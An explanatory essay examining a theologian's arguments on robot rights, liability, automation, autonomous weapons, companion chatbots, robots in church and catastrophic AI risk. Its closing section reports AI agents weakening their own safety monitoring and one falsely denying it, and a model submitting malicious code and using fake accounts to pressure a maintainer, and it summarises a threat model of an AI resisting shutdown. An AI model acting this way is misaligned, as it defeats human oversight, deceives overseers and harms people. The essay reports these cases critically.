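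Jackson and colleagues think that robots make the differences between humans look small. Christians and Muslims, for example, disagree about God, but unlike robots, both are flesh and blood. Thinking about robots reduced prejudice only slightly, and in a fifth study, with 583 people, it did not reduce prejudice overall. The effect also doesn't seem to hold for whole countries. According to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?*, the countries automating fastest have high levels of prejudice, which the researchers attribute to competition for jobs that disappear without an obvious cause.

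None of these researchers tested legal personhood, and Smith could say that it need not make robots seem human. Companies are legal persons, and nobody thinks they have feelings. But if personhood does not change how people view robots, it is hard to see how it would improve their habits. If it does change their view, it may lower their opinion of humans. Lawmakers could avoid this problem without granting personhood by fining people who attack robots, which might discourage attacks whatever people think of robots.

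### The comparison with slavery

In his guest post, Smith likens arguments against robot rights to racist ones, but he denies that robotic servitude "is identical to chattel slavery". He claims that robots offer a new way to think about race, and that the wish to build entities for forced servitude "says more about us than it does about them". He argues that the main motive for slavery was economic, with racism as the excuse, and he sees the same motive behind automation. In his interview with U.S. Catholic, he added that the word "robot" comes from a 1920 Czech play and means forced labor, and that science fiction often imagines robots as Black.

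Smith's comparison with slavery does not show that robots deserve rights. The claim "They are not like us" was a lie about enslaved Africans, who were like their owners in every way that mattered, but it is true of a delivery robot. Smith can fairly conclude that people should be suspicious of such a claim when they stand to profit from it, and should check whether it is true.

Smith objects to the view that the computer scientist Joanna Bryson defended in her 2010 essay *Robots Should Be Slaves*. She meant that robots should be servants that people own, and she later regretted using the word "slaves" because of its history. She argued that people should remain responsible for what robots do because people build them and decide their goals. She also thought that treating robots as persons would dehumanize real people. Smith wants to prevent the same harm but disagrees with her about what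 causes it. Kim and McGill's results favor Bryson, while Harrell and Traeger's give Smith some support. Smith could also reply that people will grow attached to household robots whatever philosophers recommend, so the law should prepare for it.

In *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020), Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk argue that robots are not the kind of thing that can have rights, and that debating the matter draws attention away from biased software, surveillance and the badly paid people whose labor makes AI work. They also reject the comparison with slaves, arguing that robots cannot be dehumanized because they were never human.

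Smith shares many of their concerns. His guest post discusses soap dispensers and facial recognition that fail to recognize Black people, predictive policing, and Amazon's reputation for treating its workers like machines. He can say that he wants robots to have legal protection because he cares about these workers. But a law on rest breaks would help a warehouse worker directly. A law protecting the robot beside her would help her only if it changed how her manager thinks, and Smith has not shown that it would.

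### Who pays when a robot does harm

Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a woman and breaks her hip. Today she can sue the operator or the manufacturer. If the robot were a legal person with its own liabilities, the company could argue that she should sue the robot, which may own nothing. Compulsory insurance or a fund attached to each robot could cover her costs, but the company would still have less reason to build a safer one.

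This objection helped defeat a proposal in Europe. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing any damage they caused. More than 150 specialists in law, robotics and ethics opposed the idea in a 2018 open letter. In October 2020 Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. The European Union's revised 2024 product liability law instead treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker can be liable for defects.

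Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Both states' laws also exclude animals and parts of the natural environment, which rules out Smith's example of the river. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property or marrying.

Pope Leo XIV has likewise insisted on human responsibility for AI. Smith is open to criticism here because in 2021 he wanted a robot's legal personhood to include accountability, though in 2023 he mentioned only rights and protections. If he dropped the robot's liability altogether, the maker could not shift liability to the robot. But the remaining rights and protections would look much like an animal cruelty law, and Smith would no longer have a clear reason to call them personhood.

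### The robot's own interests

So far, Smith has argued for protecting robots only for the benefit of humans. His remarks on consciousness strengthen the blogger's complaint that he leaves no room for a robot to be a real victim. When he argued in 2021 that robots could be moral agents, Smith asked, "if society cannot measure consciousness within humans, why require that of machines?" If nobody can measure consciousness, nobody can be sure that a robot lacks it, so Smith should be less confident that only humans suffer when people abuse robots.

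In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued for a realistic possibility that some AI systems would be conscious or have morally significant interests in the near future. They did not claim that any existing system met either condition, but they urged companies to start assessing their systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a research program on model welfare in April 2025. That August it let some models end conversations with persistently abusive users, in case the models had interests. The company still treated Claude's moral status as uncertain in the constitution it published for the model in January 2026.

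Others think this work is a mistake. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in August 2025 that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious, because people would start demanding rights for it. His worry is close to Bryson's. It concerns how believing AI is conscious would affect humans, so it does not settle whether a machine could suffer.

If a machine did turn out to have interests, Smith's approach might protect a different machine instead. He began with robots because they have bodies and move among people, and the risk to human character is greatest with the robots that look most alive. Welfare researchers have paid more attention to large language models, which run in data centers where passers-by can't physically mistreat them.

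## Robots in work, war, companionship and church

In *Robot Theology* (2022), Smith proposes four tests for whether Christians can accept a technology. Reader summarizes them as follows:

- It must not conflict with God's moral law.
- It must promote love as Christians understand it.
- It must foster stewardship, the biblical duty to look after the world on God's behalf.
- It must not oppress people or limit their liberty and conscience.

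Smith thinks technology is neither good nor bad in itself, so he would apply the tests case by case. In his reading of the Tower of Babel, the builders were free to collaborate through technology but wrong to try to use it to subvert their Creator.

### The four tests and a companion chatbot

A widower might talk for an hour every evening to a chatbot that a company sells as a companion. No commandment forbids talking to a machine, but the test of moral law would rule out a chatbot that claims to be a real woman, because that is a lie. The test of liberty would rule out an app that makes him feel guilty for logging off or passes his private conversations to advertisers.

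An honest chatbot that lets him leave in peace passes both tests, but love and stewardship are harder to judge. The chatbot promotes love if talking about his late wife helps him to phone his daughter, but not if he stops phoning her because he has already talked to someone that evening. Theology offers no way to predict which will happen. Stewardship might cover his money, his evenings and the electricity the chatbot uses, but the test doesn't specify how much is too much.

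A technology can meet the tests of moral law and liberty by doing no wrong, but it must do some good to meet the tests of love and stewardship. A strict reading of those two tests would rule out a chess app. According to Reader, Smith also wants machines to help people of many religions and ideologies. Not all of these people will accept a Christian definition of love. The tests work best against deception and manipulation, which most non-Christians also oppose.

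### Work and toil

Smith concludes that work is part of God's original purpose for humans because, in Genesis, God puts Adam in Eden to tend it before the Fall, when Adam and Eve disobey God. He thinks the curse that followed only turned work into toil. According to writerofminds, Smith argued in *Robotic Persons* (2021) that handing work over to robots would violate this purpose and reduce human dignity. He also feared that automation would leave some people without jobs and that employers would treat the rest like machines.

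The blogger replied that robots might remove the toil from work without eliminating the work itself. The curse that made work toilsome also made childbirth painful, and the blogger saw painkillers as a way of partly undoing that curse. Smith had written that "Christ did not come to make humanity's work easier or less painful", but to help believers see a purpose in their suffering. The blogger called this defeatist, since Christ healed people and told his disciples to do the same. Smith's evidence against leisure was also weak. He noted that people's mental health got worse when they had more free time during the 2020 lockdowns, but they were also living through mass death and isolation.

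By 2023 Smith sounded more like his critic. He told U.S. Catholic that God is "a person of healing" who inspires new technology as a common grace, meaning a gift to believers and unbelievers.

If Adam's unpaid tending of the garden is the model of work, then raising children and looking after a sick neighbor count too, and someone who loses a job can still work. But he loses his income, and on that problem Smith's economic argument is better than his theological one. In his guest post on race and robots, Smith warned that self-driving trucks could disrupt more than a million American jobs. In the 2023 interview, he said that a company would rather buy a $100,000 robotic arm, with one or two people to maintain it, than pay a whole staff. He expected goods to get cheaper but doubted that everyone would profit.

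Whether automation frees people from toil depends largely on who gets the money it saves. A truck driver who loses his job to automation might welcome the chance to do the work he always wanted to do if he has a good pension, but if he has rent to pay, he will have to take whatever toil is left. Smith also holds customers responsible. In theFormed.life's podcast episode *The Role of AI in Modern Ministry*, he suggested they ask themselves, "do I just want the product faster and cheaper?"

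### Autonomous weapons

In the military, Smith worked with the Phalanx, a gun that shoots at unmanned missiles. In *Robotic Persons* he objected to lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. He argued that they would kill more indiscriminately than soldiers because they would lack conscience and inhibitions and would misjudge targets. He also thought that armies would value their soldiers less once they had machines that could not be traumatized. "War is not reducible to mathematical computation," he wrote. But Kirkus Reviews reports that he also thought military AI might "minimize collateral damage" and bring medical aid to combat zones.

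*Violent Tech* (2023) treats these weapons as part of a wider culture of violence. Trivent Publishing lists the book's conclusion as "Guns to Gardens", which recalls Isaiah's prophecy that nations will beat their swords into plowshares. For a reader who shares that hope, a more accurate weapon is little progress if it makes violence easier to accept.

The blogger replied that autonomous weapons need not be perfect and "just need to do better than humans are doing already", and that soldiers could stay at home if machines fought each other. The blogger also dismissed Smith's claim that more technology in war has historically meant more killing, saying this was only a trend and did not address what is distinctive about robots. In Catholic Review, the bioethicist Jeffrey Bishop described a similar argument from supporters of these weapons. They hope to reduce civilian deaths and remove the human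 frailty behind atrocities such as the 1968 My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians.

But My Lai also supports Smith's view. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and fleeing villagers and rescued some of the villagers. A machine would not have killed out of rage or fear, but it also would not have refused if a commander had entered the village as a target. A weapon could therefore identify targets better than the average soldier and still remove the chance that somebody disobeys a criminal order. The blogger thinks engineers could teach a machine moral rules, including when to refuse, but shares Smith's doubt that military developers would make this a priority.

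For robots to fight only robots, both sides must also have them and must fight far from any town. If only one side has them, its government may go to war more readily because none of its own soldiers will die.

The political theorist Elke Schwarz, who wrote the foreword to *Violent Tech*, has defended critics of autonomous weapons against the charge that they idealize human soldiers, in a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (Schwarz and Renic 2025). One can admit that soldiers are often cruel and still object to giving the decision to kill to a machine that does not understand what a life is worth. The Vatican takes a similar position. According to Catholic Moral Theology, it called for a permanent ban in 2024 and stated that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". The same source reports that the United States voted against a United Nations resolution on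 these weapons in November 2025.

AI-assisted systems reportedly generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the opening hours of the 2026 Iran war, according to The Patriot Post's *Can a Machine Fight a Just War?*. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) links over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings to a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. The reports show how AI can speed up targeting, but not how weapons that attack on their own would perform.

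### Sex robots that can refuse

Smith dislikes sex robots but did not call for a ban in *Robotic Persons*. He wanted the robots to judge each encounter and be free to refuse, because he feared that people used to a partner with no choice would expect the same of humans. Rejection teaches selfish people to behave better, and they would not learn this from a robot that always agrees. For similar reasons, he opposed giving child abusers robots as a substitute for victims. He thought this would strengthen their desire and might lead to crimes against real children.

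Because Smith denies that the robot can be a victim, the only purpose of its refusal can be to train the user. That might work if the robot could end the encounter, for instance by shutting down. A robot that only protests would let its owner practice ignoring a refusal. Critics made this complaint in 2017 about Roxxxy, a sex robot that TrueCompanion advertised with a personality that disliked sexual advances. The maker would also decide how often the robot refused, and would have a commercial reason to make refusals rare.

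The blogger asks why a sex robot that can refuse its owner should count as a moral agent when a military robot does not. Smith could answer that the military robot's mistakes are more serious, since wrongly firing kills somebody while wrongly refusing sex only disappoints the owner. Refusing is also a safe default that takes little judgment. But this defense works just as well if neither robot is a moral agent, so Smith wouldn't need to claim that the sex robot is one. If he keeps that claim and still holds that consciousness is not required, he can't rule out a military robot as a moral agent simply because it lacks an inner life.

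### Robots as animals and as friends

In 2023, Smith favored an analogy from Kate Darling, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In her book *The New Breed*, she compares robots with animals, which people have long used for work and company without mistaking them for humans. Smith told U.S. Catholic that robots are likewise neither human nor alien, and "have a communal role to play". He liked the analogy because it means people needn't keep asking whether AI will ever be human. He is sure it won't be, though he expects it to fool people.

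Comparing robots to dogs works better for a robot that fetches things than for a chatbot, which can tell its user that it missed him. Unlike a dog, a chatbot is also under a company's control. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, a popular companion chatbot, removed its erotic role play, and many users complained that their companions had changed overnight. According to *The New Breed*, a Times Higher Education review of her book, Darling worries more about the companies behind robots than about robots replacing human partners.

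In *Robot Theology*, Smith adds the rule that friendship with a robot may supplement human friendship but must not replace it, because that would devalue human relationships. Reader wondered whether friendships with nonhumans might sometimes be more reliable and secure. The rule is hard on anyone who has no human friends, such as a housebound woman whom nobody visits. The rule also matters to many people. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) cites research in which 72 percent of teenagers had used an AI companion.

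Experiments can test whether people who start using chatbots to supplement human company end up replacing it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. On average, participants ended slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused both changes.

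People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more emotionally, even after accounting for their starting levels. This fits Smith's rule, but the differences were small, and participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The researchers assigned conversation topics at random, and those results fit his rule less well. People who had personal conversations ended slightly lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked, but they depended on the chatbot less.

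Guingrich and Graziano (2025) ran a smaller trial with the comparison group that Fang and colleagues lacked. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, they assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who wanted company more tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and people who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships, whether good or bad. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that, four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

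Three weeks may be too short for a chatbot to replace human company. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Of the 331 who were still using chatbots, 173 had described using them for companionship in the first survey, and 217 did so in the second. People who used the service more intensively at first tended to use it more for companionship later. In the second survey, the people most engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

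Smith would predict this pattern, but chatbot use was only weakly linked to well-being through reduced time with others, with a standardized effect of about −0.02. Zhang and colleagues also measured time with others only at the second survey, so they cannot tell whether chatbot use reduced people's time with friends or people turned to chatbots because they were already seeing friends less. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants had dropped out by then.

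Some evidence favors Reader. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), which is mostly about the dangers, cites a study by De Freitas and colleagues in which AI companions relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. That could benefit the housebound woman, who would have no friendship for the chatbot to displace. Smith's rule is sensible advice for the widower with a daughter to phone, but the evidence so far does not show that an ordinary amount of chatting will lead him to break it.

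### Robots in church

Smith applies the same rule to ministry. In 2023 he said that churches should treat AI as "a supplement, not as a substitute", much as they treat online services, and that robots would never replace clergy or caregivers. He wanted churches to try AI the way hospitals use therapy dogs. On theFormed.life's podcast he discussed using AI to draft prayer templates and help translate the Bible. Such uses are easier for him to accept because, in *Robot Theology*, he is open to presence without a body.

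Koons (2025), an Episcopal priest, is more restrictive. In *The priesthood of all chatbots?*, he grants that AI probably has good uses in church but excludes prayer and preaching. Some churches have already gone further than either man recommends. Boston University mentions AI-written sermons and apps that supposedly channel Jesus, and reports that some believers worry about clergy passing off a machine's work as their own. Nord's *Robotics in Christian Religious Practice* discusses BlessU2, a robot that German Protestants built to give blessings.

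The best experiments on robot preachers come from Joshua Conrad Jackson, who also led the studies of robots and prejudice, and his colleagues. The first study in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023) took place at Kodaiji, a 400-year-old Buddhist temple in Kyoto that had introduced an android preacher to spark interest in Buddhism, as KQED reports. The researchers surveyed 398 visitors and found that they considered the android less credible than human priests. At a Taoist temple in Singapore, the researchers randomly assigned 239 people to hear a sermon from either a priest or a humanoid robot. Those who heard the robot found it less credible and gave the temple less money. Finally, 274 American Christians read a sermon online, and those who believed an AI had written it found it less credible. This was partly because people doubted the machine had a mind.

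These results support Smith's prediction that robots won't replace clergy, but they count against his assumption that robots can safely supplement them. Kodaiji kept its human priests, and people still thought less of a temple that used a robot. The online experiment suggests that a pastor who drafts sermons with AI may lose credibility if he tells the congregation. If he hides it, he is deceiving them, which Smith's test of moral law forbids. Smith said in 2023 that people sometimes trust search engines more than other people. That may be true when they want a fact, but listeners seem to want a preacher who believes what he preaches.

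A later trial in Switzerland was better received. In 2024 a Catholic chapel in Lucerne put an AI avatar of Jesus in its confessional for two months. Marco Schmid, the theologian who led the project, said that about two-thirds of the more than 230 people who gave feedback found it a spiritual experience. They had chosen to try it, though, and nobody compared their answers with those of people who had spoken to a priest.

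### Catastrophic risk

In the introduction to *Robotic Persons*, Smith cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) warned that a machine far more capable than humans could destroy them. Bostrom wanted people to stop arguing about when such a machine would arrive and start planning. Smith agreed, writing that it would be irresponsible not to plan for the existential risks. Two years later, he told U.S. Catholic that Bostrom was at one extreme, with those who fear technology will end humanity, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil was at the other, with those who expect a utopia. Smith rejected both views as too fatalistic. He called the *Terminator* films' picture of AI unrealistic because humans and machines have long worked in teams.

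These positions are compatible because a person can take precautions against a harm without expecting it to happen. In 2023 Smith still thought AI needed careful regulation, according to Sprinkle in *Will AI Kill Us All or Help Us Write Better Sermons?*. But his attention had moved to harms that AI was already causing. In his review of Gunkel, Smith wrote that simple mathematical models can do harm without any advanced AI.

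Smith's dismissal of the Terminator does not answer Bostrom's argument. Bostrom's machine pursues a goal that its makers specified badly, and it resists people only because they might stop it, not out of hatred or rebellion. That is close to Smith's own view of AI as computation without concern for anyone. The long history of human-machine teams also gives little reason for reassurance, because the Phalanx could not plan ways around its crew.

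In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said the behavior could be benign over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic called this a severe form of dishonesty.

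Nobody died in these cases, and none resembles the *Terminator* films, so Smith could fairly say that they do not prove the prophets of doom right. But he had attributed the danger mainly to people who abuse machines, train them on biased data or use them to cut jobs, whereas OpenAI's agents weakened human oversight without being asked to. In *Religion And Rogue AI*, James McGrath, writing as religionprof (2026), likewise worries less that AI will become sentient and rebel than that people will treat it as divine, a form of idolatry that Smith also warns about in *Robot Theology*. The kind of failure OpenAI reported requires neither sentience nor rebellion, and it calls for the planning that Smith recommended in 2021.
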